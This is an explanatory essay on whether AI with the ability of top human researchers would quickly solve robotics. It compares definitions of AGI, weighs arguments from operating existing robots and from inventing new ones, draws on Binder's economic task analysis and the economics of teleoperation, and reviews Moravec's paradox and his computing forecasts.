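# Would Human-Level AI Quickly Solve Robotics?

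## What the claim says and why AGI definitions depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across cognitive work, such as reasoning, writing, programming, planning and research. Definitions differ on whether it must also match them at physical work, such as wiring a house or turning a patient in bed, but most current definitions do not require it. A common defence of leaving out physical work is that the omission would not matter for long, because a system as able as the best human researchers would soon design the robot bodies it lacked and the software to control them.

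The claim predicts that AI with the cognitive ability of top human researchers would solve robotics within a few years, without a separate breakthrough made by people. "Solving robotics" covers four different steps: operating existing robots, which means getting useful work out of the arms, wheeled machines and humanoids that laboratories and factories already own; inventing better methods of controlling how any robot moves; designing better bodies, with hands, joints, motors and batteries that do not exist yet; and manufacturing millions of machines, which requires factories, suppliers and materials. An AI system can do much of the work on control quickly in software, whereas a new hand has to be built and tested before anyone can learn whether its tendons fray. Good evidence about one step can therefore be nearly useless for judging another, and a person can reasonably accept the claim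 for control software while rejecting it for gearboxes.

Knowing how to build capable robots is also different from having enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a million capable robots exist when someone finishes an excellent design, and that the economy could use a billion. Reaching a billion would take about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, if the number of robots doubles every T years, growing from N₀ to N takes T × log₂(N/N₀) years. The increase to a billion would take about five years if the number doubled every six months, and about twenty if it doubled every two years. Somebody could therefore believe that AGI would produce the design within months and still expect human plumbers to have work for another generation.

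The meaning of "quickly" depends on when the period begins and ends. It could begin when a laboratory first has a system of the required ability, or later, when there is enough computing power to run many copies of it. It could end when a robot first demonstrates that it can do most manual jobs, when such a robot first costs less than the worker it replaces, or when there are enough robots to measurably affect employment statistics. Those moments could be a decade or more apart.

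"Without a separate breakthrough made by people" can also be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the AI system would have to do everything itself, including building the first prototype. A more natural reading lets the system instruct people, pay them and use their factories, provided that the missing ideas come from the AI. Human roboticists are also making progress. If capable robots arrive three years after AGI because of research that people had nearly finished anyway, the timetable will have been right, but the reasoning behind it will remain unproven.

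### How a robot acts

A robot runs a loop. Its sensors (cameras, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, sometimes force or touch sensors) produce readings. A control policy, which is a program or neural network, uses those readings to pick the next command. Actuators, the parts that produce motion or force, carry out the command. They are typically electric motors with gears. The readings change, and the loop starts again. In symbols, the policy is a function π that maps an observation oₜ to an action aₜ = π(oₜ), and much of robotics consists of looking for a good π. Many robots split the job between a slower layer that decides several times a second where the hand should go and a faster one that adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. A chatbot can spend a minute on an answer, but a robot has to react quickly because a glass slipping out of its gripper hits the floor in well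 under a second.

There are three usual ways to get a policy. The oldest is programming, in which engineers write the movements, or the equations that generate them, by hand. This works very well on a welding line because each car body arrives in the same place. It works badly on a heap of laundry, since nobody can list every case in advance.

Another way is imitation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to output the command that the person would have given. Roboticists call the network a vision-language-action model (VLA) if it takes images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Each hour of demonstration takes an hour of a person's time, and a small error can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered.

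Reinforcement learning in simulation doesn't need a person to drive the robot. A virtual copy of the robot, often thousands of copies at once, tries out movements in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage. The learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase its score from a reward function, a piece of code that rates the behaviour. Sim-to-real transfer, which means using a skill learned in simulation on a physical robot, is difficult because simulated friction, contact and motor lag never quite match the real ones.

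A newer route is direct control, in which a general-purpose model chooses the robot's movements itself, without a separately trained policy. Direct control has improved greatly since September 2026, so any older statement about what such models cannot do with a robot should be given with its date.

How plausible the claim is depends partly on how robots acquire skills. An AI system that writes excellent code could clearly help by writing control programs and reward functions. But people produce teleoperation data by spending hours moving robots, and greater intelligence doesn't directly supply those hours, though it might reduce how many a robot needs.

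### Physical skill in definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes physical skills most explicitly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses a standard psychological model of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% is AGI. In the paper's scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5, in 2025, reached 57%.

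Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch on purpose. The only motor skill they include is "pointer fluency", one of ten items under speed and so worth 1% of the total. It measures how fast and accurately the system moves a mouse pointer, for example when it draws as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. A visual reasoning question comes close to testing manipulation, but the system only has to pick the path a zipper should take to close a suitcase. A system could therefore score 99% after failing the pointer test completely, and 100% without ever having moved a robot arm. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, and they place it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

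The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has given two rather different answers. In the paper that introduced its "Levels of AGI", *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and related concepts and found that most concern cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. The clear exception was a set of five tests from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. As a compromise, Morris and colleagues counted physical ability as making a system more general but did not require it for AGI. They also wanted definitions to depend on what a system could do, not on whether anyone has deployed it, because deployment runs into legal, social and ethical obstacles that have little to do with ability. This rule is reasonable for software, because a program that can do one company's accounts can do a million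 companies' accounts as soon as there are chips to run it. But a policy that can lay bricks needs a robot at every wall, so the gap between potential and deployment in robotics depends partly on how many robots have been built.

Three of the same researchers helped write the laboratory's newer framework, which includes physical abilities again. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties. One is "generation", the ability to produce outputs, including text, speech, thoughts and actions. The actions include motor control, which the paper defines as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. The paper mentions touch as useful for cooking or manufacturing but leaves it out of the detailed list. It also doesn't fix a formula for combining the tasks within a faculty, so it is hard to tell how much a clumsy system's score would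 fall. Under a simple average, high scores for writing could make up for low scores for motor control.

The best-known definition of AGI does not exclude physical work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bricklaying is economically valuable work, so on a plain reading some physical labour counts. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this because it had shut its robotics research division in 2021, but they were inferring it from a business decision that is now old. The word "most" matters more. If non-physical work makes up well over half of the total by value, a system could meet the definition without doing any physical work. That share also changes with the economy. *AGI Defined*, a summary of the DeepMind paper, illustrates this with a joke that the internal combustion engine would have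 met the charter's definition in the early 1900s, when farming made up 70% of the world's work. OpenAI now seems to rely on the term less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that give AGI a smaller place than the charter did.

Forecasters need definitions that somebody can eventually check, and they tend to exclude physical work explicitly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the threshold at a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists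 and, if so, expected it in 2050. This definition excludes physical work twice, first by occupation and then by task. A robotics engineer presumably has a mainly non-physical job, so the system would have to outperform a very good one on non-physical tasks, but it would not have to assemble a prototype or work out by feel why a joint is binding. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares the predictions of AI forecasters under a looser definition with the same limit, the automation of "most purely cognitive labor", and concedes that this definition is a stretch for some of them.

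The forecasting site Metaculus runs one question on a "weakly general" system and a harder one on a fully general system. The harder question has a robotic requirement, so anyone who answers it has to take a view on robots, which people who answer the Forecasting Research Institute's question can avoid. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, the system must be able to do things like assemble a car from a demonstration or written instructions. It must also pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the human questioner tries to expose it as a machine. In 2023 the site's forecasters expected such a system in October 2031. A later copy of the forecast on the Longterm Wiki, from early 2026, gives August 2032.

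| Source | Human standard | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Excluded, apart from 1% for moving a pointer |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Adds generality, not required |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | Motor control listed, weight left open |
| OpenAI | Humans at most economically valuable work | Not mentioned |
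| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded by occupation and by task |
| Metaculus, as The Decoder describes it | Expertise in various fields | Required |

Apart from the question of hands, the standards in the middle column are lower than the one in the claim, which concerns AI as good as the best human researchers. Neither a well-educated adult nor the median holder of a school-leaving certificate could design a better robot hand, however many years they had. A system could score 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues without matching the best researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard comes closest, but the 90th percentile of a profession is still some way below its top. People who say that AGI will solve robotics are therefore usually assuming something stronger than the definition of AGI, without saying so. Running very many copies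 at high speed might close part of that gap, but this needs a separate argument.

### Why definitions leave the body out

One reason to leave physical ability out of a definition of AGI is to measure thinking by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", which is reasonable, since a better gripper does not make a robot's software more intelligent. But this assumes that the mind can be cleanly separated from the body. Morris and colleagues allow that a system might need a body to acquire some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks require, and Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* (2025) notes that some people regard embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as a precondition of AGI. If they are right, a good part of robotics will have to be solved before anyone reaches AGI, and the claim that human-level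 AI would quickly solve robotics will have little left to predict.

Another reason to leave physical skill out of the definition is fairness to disabled people. Nobody thinks Stephen Hawking lacked general intelligence because he could not pick up a cup, so a definition that required dexterity would be wrong about people as well as machines. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes a "Helen-Hawking model" of AGI, named after Hawking and the deafblind author Helen Keller, which has human-level cognition without overall human-level physical ability. Such a system would still need some way to perceive the world and act on it, though a screen, keyboard and mouse might be enough. This seems right as a point about what "intelligence" means, but it doesn't settle who would do physical work such as fixing a roof. Hawking relied on other people for physical tasks, and an AI system without a body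 would have to as well.

Convenience is probably a bigger reason for leaving physical tasks out of AGI definitions than the few explicit appeals to it suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that anyone can check by hand whether an AI system solves the tasks on their list. Most of those tasks require only a computer. A test of bed-making needs a robot, a bed and someone to crumple the sheets again after each attempt, and when the robot fails, it may be unclear whether the model or a motor was at fault. This inconvenience dates from the start of the field, when, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls, AI researchers had very few ways to connect sensors to a computer or to let a computer control actuators.

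The remaining reason for leaving physical skill out of the definition is the claim itself, that robots will follow soon after AGI. It is the only forecast among the reasons, so it is the only one that evidence about robots could overturn. Even if AI never improved robots, it would still make sense to measure cognition separately, to avoid a definition that implies Stephen Hawking lacked general intelligence, and to prefer tests that run on a laptop. But we could no longer infer from the arrival of AGI that machines can do people's jobs or soon will.

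Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a less flattering history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Earlier visions of general AI included physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. The later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell recounts that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The trouble machines have with objects is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is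 easy for people is often hard for machines.

If that is right, the goal changed because part of it was too hard, and the principled reasons came afterwards. The record partly supports her. Morris and colleagues mention that physical abilities seem to lag behind the rest in the same passage that makes physical skill optional. But they also trace the emphasis on cognitive tasks to Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI in the early 2000s, so a definition that left out physical skill was available from near the start. Both accounts could be true, since a narrow definition may have existed all along and become popular when robots fell short of expectations.

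The choice of definition matters because the physical part of the economy is large. More than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour and are likely to keep doing so. The figure is rough, since building firms employ accountants and software firms employ cleaners, but it indicates how much work a purely cognitive AGI would at first be unable to do. If the claim is true, this gap hardly matters, because automated building sites would follow AGI within a few years. If it is false, two people who both expect "AGI by 2035" may be expecting very different economies. In one online discussion of a definition of AGI, a reader raised this quarter of GDP and asked how plausible it was that capable robots would arrive within a few years of AI that could handle most knowledge work. The person who replied cited recent progress in robot software, the help that such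 an AI could give, and the heavy investment that would follow once the goal looked close, but called all of this "handwaving".

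## The argument that general intelligence is enough to automate physical work

More detailed versions of the argument describe two routes from general intelligence to automated physical work. On the operation route, the AI controls existing robots, much as a person does with a headset and hand controllers. On the invention route, the AI does robotics research to produce better control software and better bodies. The two routes have different requirements, though they are easy to confuse in conversation. Operation needs robot bodies that are already good enough, while invention can start from bad ones but needs time to build and test their replacements.

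### Operating the robots that exist

The operation route starts from how quickly people learn to use machines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less is very unlikely by 2043. In the discussion under the paper's forum version, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected, among other points, that people pick up new physical skills, including operating unfamiliar machinery, within tens of hours.

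Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* is a sceptical essay about robotics after an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability). One reader replied that people get good at using an arbitrary teleoperated robot after hours of practice, so an AI that couldn't substantially beat them at it would not be the product of a true intelligence explosion. In the reader's view, robotics as a whole would become "no harder than teleoperated robotics".

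Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A robot body that exists today can do the job when a competent person is at the controls.
2. That person contributes only perception, judgement and commands, all of which travel over a data link.
3. An AI with human-level cognition can supply the same things, fast enough.
4. Enough of these robots exist, or somebody can build them.

If all of this is true, no one has to invent anything. In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola pictures a general-purpose model in the cloud as the "puppeteer" of many robots, so that any machine with an internet connection could become more capable without new sensors, motors or onboard chips. Intelligence would spread through existing robots much faster than it does when engineers fit each type with its own software. Isola conceded that robots controlled this way were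 still far less capable than dedicated systems, with long delays between commands.

Recent experiments with novice operators mostly support the argument's claim about people. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which presents a portable teleoperation system, ten people with no experience of such systems watched a three-minute video and then attempted two tasks. Many completed the first task on their first try, and all ten completed it at least once. In *LapSurgie* (2025), twelve novices used a remotely controlled humanoid for keyhole-surgery exercises. They were about as accurate as with a dedicated surgical robot, but much slower.

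An hour at the controls seems to be enough to do something useful but not to do it dependably. The novices in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) had to practise for at least ten minutes and succeed 20 times before the real trials began. With the standard display, they then succeeded in 320 of 600 trials (53%), while four experts succeeded in 360 of 400 (90%). All of these exercises were also short, and none required a full day's work such as rewiring a house.

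### Inventing the robots that don't exist

In the invention route, AI systems working as researchers would solve robotics along with other research problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in his 2024 essays on superintelligence. *Situational Awareness Summarized* reports that he considers robotics mostly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, the sort of problem a very large number of fast AI researchers ought to be good at.

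Christiano's version of the argument does not depend on how capable today's robots are. He reasoned that people learn to do research and development after about 20 years of experience, so an AI that thinks ten times faster, in computer environments that also run at least ten times faster, could get the same experience in two years. He thought that if physical tasks turned out to be very hard for AI, it would most likely automate research first, and that research would then lead to the automation of physical labour.

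This route works only if AI is as good as expert researchers, robotics lacks ideas rather than data or materials, and there is a quick way to find out which ideas work. An essay in Inference Magazine questions the last condition. An AI laboratory can test on a computer whether a new training method produces a better AI researcher, but testing whether that researcher has designed a better robot requires running the robot, which is slow and costs money. The essay predicts that good simulations will reduce the number of prototypes but not eliminate them, and it argues that even perfect software would be limited by today's robot hands and motors.

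Another reader of the essay broke the delay into steps. At first there are too few robots and their hardware isn't good enough, however good the software is. People therefore have to do the physical part of the research and build the factories, and the loop from research to robots to more research speeds up gradually until it no longer needs people. On this account the invention route still works but takes longer, and how much longer depends on how long each round of building takes. Second Thoughts, which called the case for quick robots "handwaving", said AI would probably speed up work on robot software but was less sure about hardware.

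### Binder's count of the tasks

The most detailed case for the operation route is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder asks what would happen to the economy if AI could do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. For physical work, he asks only whether robots could do the jobs an economy needs to build more robots, chips, power plants and factories, not whether they could do every human job.

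Binder starts from the US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Government statisticians take years to compile the tables, so the latest detailed set describes 2017. He keeps the production methods of that year, replaces human labour with the equivalent robots and chips, and works out which mix of industries could reproduce itself. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result, while restaurants, schools and law firms almost disappear.

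He breaks these industries down into tasks by looking up the occupations they employ in O*NET, a US government database that lists the activities in each occupation. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over. More than half of the labour is either unnecessary in such an economy or could be done by a remote worker. Operating machines accounts for 6% of the labour, perception for 8% and manual work for 33%. Of the manual work, about half is in factories, 32% is in the field and 18% is in maintenance and repair.

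| Kind of task | Share of all labour | How AI would take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded, or possible remotely | about 53% | Software |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI in place of the driver |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | 0.33 × 0.50 ≈ 16.5% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
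| Manual work in the field | 0.33 × 0.32 ≈ 10.6% | Construction machines with arms and interchangeable tools |
| Manual maintenance and repair | 0.33 × 0.18 ≈ 5.9% | Roughly humanoid robots, and equipment redesigned for them |

He is most confident about factories. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but programming one for a job often costs several times the price of the arm. An AI controlling the arm would remove most of that cost. It could also notice and fix faults, so a process that goes wrong once in a thousand cycles would no longer need a human minder.

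Maintenance is the hard part, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Binder proposes partly to redesign the work. A robot can pull out a failed module and take it to a bench for repair, and designers of a new plant can leave room for a machine to reach the cables.

He concedes that an attempt to automate everything today would fail on some tasks, which he guesses are a few percent of the total. These are mainly tasks that people do by feel, without seeing, such as reaching a fastener inside a cabinet, and the routing of floppy cables. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a car's wiring harness from end to end. A larger group of tasks could be automated only awkwardly, on equipment designed for human hands.

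The "few percent" has less support than the other figures. Binder judges that construction work looks coarse and heavy enough for machines, but he acknowledges that a rigorous treatment would grade each task from already demonstrated to truly hard, which he has not done. Construction belongs to the field category, which is 10.6% of the total, so misjudging a third of that category would add as many resistant tasks as he expects in the whole economy. The weighting is also rough because it counts the people who perform an activity, not the hours they spend on it, so ten minutes of paperwork can weigh as much as a morning of pipe-fitting.

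His results also don't transfer to the economy people live in. He leaves out most jobs like nursing, cooking and hairdressing, where people use their hands all day, because a robot factory can manage without them. Someone could accept all of his percentages and still doubt that a robot will soon be able to turn a patient in bed. Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the EA Forum and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. His criticism seems fair for the tasks as well as the growth estimates, since Binder mostly argues by finding a plausible machine for each job.

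Binder argues that even if more tasks resist automation, people released from automated jobs could do them. If a share s of the work still needs people, the existing workforce can support 1/s times today's output. Production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short if one task in 20 still needed people, 17-fold if only maintenance did, and only threefold if all manual work did.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised a difficulty with this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He said that the tasks machines can't do are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. The formula assumes that human labour can be used anywhere, so it gives an upper limit on how much work the remaining workers could cover.

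### From remote work to real-time control

The operation route assumes that an AI with human-level cognition could operate a machine in real time. Binder argues that it could, because an AI able to do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.

These examples support only part of the argument. An engineer needs spatial reasoning but can take an hour over a drawing, and an animator does not have to keep a character balanced in real time. Some remote jobs do demand quick reactions, such as flying a drone or operating a crane from a distant control room, but a definition of AGI restricted to non-physical work may leave those out. Binder accepts that someone could draw the line there. He thinks an AI that could do all the paperwork and programming but could not learn to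 run a machine is logically possible, but that developers are unlikely to build one.

Existing language models can be good at reasoning but bad at controlling a robot directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but did much better when they gave instructions to a pretrained controller. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Their slowness doesn't fully explain the failures, because the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out their next move.

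By October a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had done better with a robot arm. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had a 40% success rate on physical tasks for which it had no training or demonstrations. None of these systems is an AGI, so their failures can't refute a claim about what an AGI could do. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a system that is good at desk work will also be good at motor control.

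Binder replies to the concern about speed that a large model could run only the slower layer of control and leave the fast layer to a smaller network. This is probably right, but somebody has to train the smaller network for each kind of body, so the operation route then needs some of the software research that belongs to the invention route.

People also disagree about how long an AI would need to learn to operate a machine. A person can learn to drive in tens of hours, but has already spent years walking around and avoiding obstacles. Christiano acknowledged this and answered that AI systems would also have relevant experience, from predicting physical environments, imitating experts and acting in simulations. Extrapolating from existing reinforcement learning, he supposed that a system might need 10,000 successive attempts, with many copies practising in parallel at each stage. If each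 attempt took an hour, this would take a little over a year.

Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the paper, replied that practicing in parallel works for a game like Go because a computer can simulate the board exactly and score the result automatically. Driving has neither advantage, he said, so companies had to send out fleets with human supervisors, and their software still learned more slowly than a teenager does. Christiano thought this showed only that nobody yet had algorithms that learn the way people do, which an AGI would have by assumption. Sanders partly agreed, saying the task would be much easier if early AGIs could learn from very few examples.

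Much therefore depends on whether "human-level cognition" includes the human ability to learn a physical skill from little practice. If it does, the operation route needs only good enough robot bodies. If AGI means expert performance at a long list of desk jobs, learned from enormous amounts of text and computer practice, each new physical skill may require something closer to a year of parallel attempts on physical machines.

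### What a teleoperated demonstration proves

When a person loads a dishwasher by remotely controlling a humanoid robot, this shows that the robot's joints, motors and grippers were good enough for that dishwasher on that occasion. This evidence is useful because it tests the robot's hardware separately from its software. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery.

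Binder also cites amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A clever controller can evidently do a lot with a crude gripper, though amputees can still use the rest of their bodies to brace, balance and reach.

A failed demonstration is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the connection between person and machine may be at fault. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, a display that made key points on the hand more visible raised novices' successes from 320 to 441 out of 600. Practice can help show whether the connection is at fault.

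*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) had surgeons and novices move eye-surgery instruments by hand and through a robot. Their times with the robot were still falling after four trials. The gap between hand and robot did not detectably change on measures that depend on the robot's speed limit and its joint range, which neither human nor artificial skill can extend. The experiment could not rule out a small improvement on these measures.

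Even a successful demonstration shows almost nothing about how quickly a robot will wear out. Lee contrasts a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days with a human body that works for decades. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots are much simpler, but six years after Lee saw them working well on a university campus, they were still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs and thin profit margins were part of the reason.

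Binder grants that choreographed videos are a poor guide to reliability and that frequent breakdowns would be a practical barrier. He expects ordinary engineering to solve this, since manufacturers already sell industrial arms sealed for work in foundries. But those arms are bolted to the floor and draw power from the wall, so their durability is weak evidence of how long a walking robot's ankles will last.

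In their debate, Cotra leaned towards thinking that humanoids are held back more by "bad brains" than by bad bodies, while Lee thought their bodies also fell well short. They agreed that cost and repairability matter as well as dexterity. Lee conceded that cheap, dependable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. So the operation route may need a body less like a human one than the demonstrations suggest, but that body has to last, and a video of someone folding a shirt can't show whether it will.

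### Why teleoperated labour is rare

Sanders made the strongest objection to the operation route. He wrote that plenty of generally intelligent people would gladly control robots for a dollar an hour, but hardly anyone employs them to do it. If existing robots lacked only intelligence, companies could have hired people to supply it long ago. He concluded that robot bodies are not good enough for most human jobs. Human bodies, by contrast, repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent sensors.

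Some teleoperated labour exists. *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls*, a HeraldNet column by Parmy Olson, describes about six operators in the Philippines who steered robots with virtual-reality headsets. Their employer mainly wanted recordings to train the robots, so the operators repeated simple movements, such as dropping a bottle into a bin.

Binder replies that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, as in a reactor or on the seabed. Anywhere else, a company would have paid for both a robot and its operator when it could have just paid a worker. Without a cheap controller there was little reason to build general-purpose robot bodies, so their absence doesn't show that they are hard to build.

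This explains a good deal, but it explains less when the operator earns far less than the worker on site. Teleoperation saves money when (r + c)/s is less than w, where r is the remote operator's hourly wage, c is the robot's cost per hour of use, s is the robot's speed as a fraction of the worker's, and w is the local hourly wage. Binder's illustrative figures are $30 an hour for a worker and $30,000 for a robot, and Sanders's figure for the operator is $1 an hour. If the robot works at half the worker's speed, c has to be below $14, so the robot must last about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of ordinary shifts, even if it needs no repairs.

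If robots could do that across many jobs, offshore teleoperation should be a large industry. It isn't, which suggests that robots have been slower than half speed, less durable or more prone to failure, or that network delays and the trouble of organising it have put companies off. An AI at the controls would remove some of these problems, because it could read the joint sensors directly, without a headset, and run in the same building. It would not reduce gear wear or extend battery life.

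Sanders was also writing in 2023. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, now sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so the lack of remote workers in 2023 is weaker evidence about today's robots. The reader who defended the operation route in a comment on the Inference essay thought teleoperated robots were already cheaper and more capable than people assume, but said they had looked into it only briefly.

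Christiano conceded more in his reply than Binder does. He wrote that when he said powerful AI could manage with existing robots, he meant AI above human level, and that he assumed human-level AGI would need cheap, human-like bodies to do human-level physical labour. He considered the question a digression because he expected automated research to matter far more. His opponents, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, gave a 60% chance that someone would invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale by 2043, provided that AI had arrived at a workable cost.

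## Moravec's paradox and the argument that physical skill is harder than research

In the invention route, robotics is one more research problem that enough capable AI researchers would solve. Moravec's paradox is the best-known reason to suspect that robotics is unusually hard. In its popular form, the paradox is that what people find hard is easy for computers, and vice versa. If that were a reliable rule, an AI could outdo every living mathematician while a robot that can change a nappy was still decades away.

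### What Moravec observed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it would be difficult or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful, quotes the passage in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

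AI researchers in the 1960s expected the opposite. Their programs solved puzzles, arithmetic word problems and first-year calculus, and Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* recounts that the researchers assumed vision and control of a body would be easy to add afterwards. They reasoned that since programs could already do a college student's work, matching a toddler couldn't take much more effort.

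As a doctoral student at Stanford, Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera mounted on bicycle wheels. It stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed its images, rolled forward a metre, and stopped again, according to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of his interview with New York magazine. His supervisor John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls concluding that those computers could not handle even simple stereo vision in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system.

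Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see and move well to survive, and over hundreds of millions of years they evolved brain circuits that are extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it. In *The Universal Robot*, he added that we don't notice our physical skill because all humans and most animals share it. Arithmetic feels hard because the brain is badly organised for it. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he estimated that people spend minutes using hundreds of billions of neurons to do sums that a few hundred, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds.

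### His forecasts and what happened

Moravec tried to work out how much computing power a robot would need to match a person. He started from the retina, because scientists understand it better than most nervous tissue. Its circuitry watches about a million small patches of the image and checks each one for an edge or a movement ten times a second. His own vision programs needed at least 100 instructions per check, so matching a retina would take

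10⁶ patches × 10 checks per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry, which gives 7.5 × 10¹³, or roughly 10¹⁴, instructions per second. This scaling is the weakest step because it assumes that a gram of any brain tissue computes as much as a gram of retina. In 1988, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got a tenth of this figure.

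As the estimate rose, the expected date slipped. Moravec's 2004 account gives this history:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
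| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The later forecasts look good. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, puts the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single H100, a chip used in AI data centres. An H100 costs far more than $1,000, so this supports Moravec's target for computing power better than his target for price. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". A satirical dialogue published by MIRI (2021), an AI safety organisation, is less favourable and has Moravec projecting strong AI for about 2010. But Moravec's own summaries of the book give 40 years for an affordable machine.

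His forecasts for robots did much worse. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, judged that his near-term predictions from 1988 had held up, except that there were still no household robots. He then forecast factory vehicles that could work in unmapped areas by about 2000, small home vacuum cleaners with the same spatial awareness by 2005, and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010.

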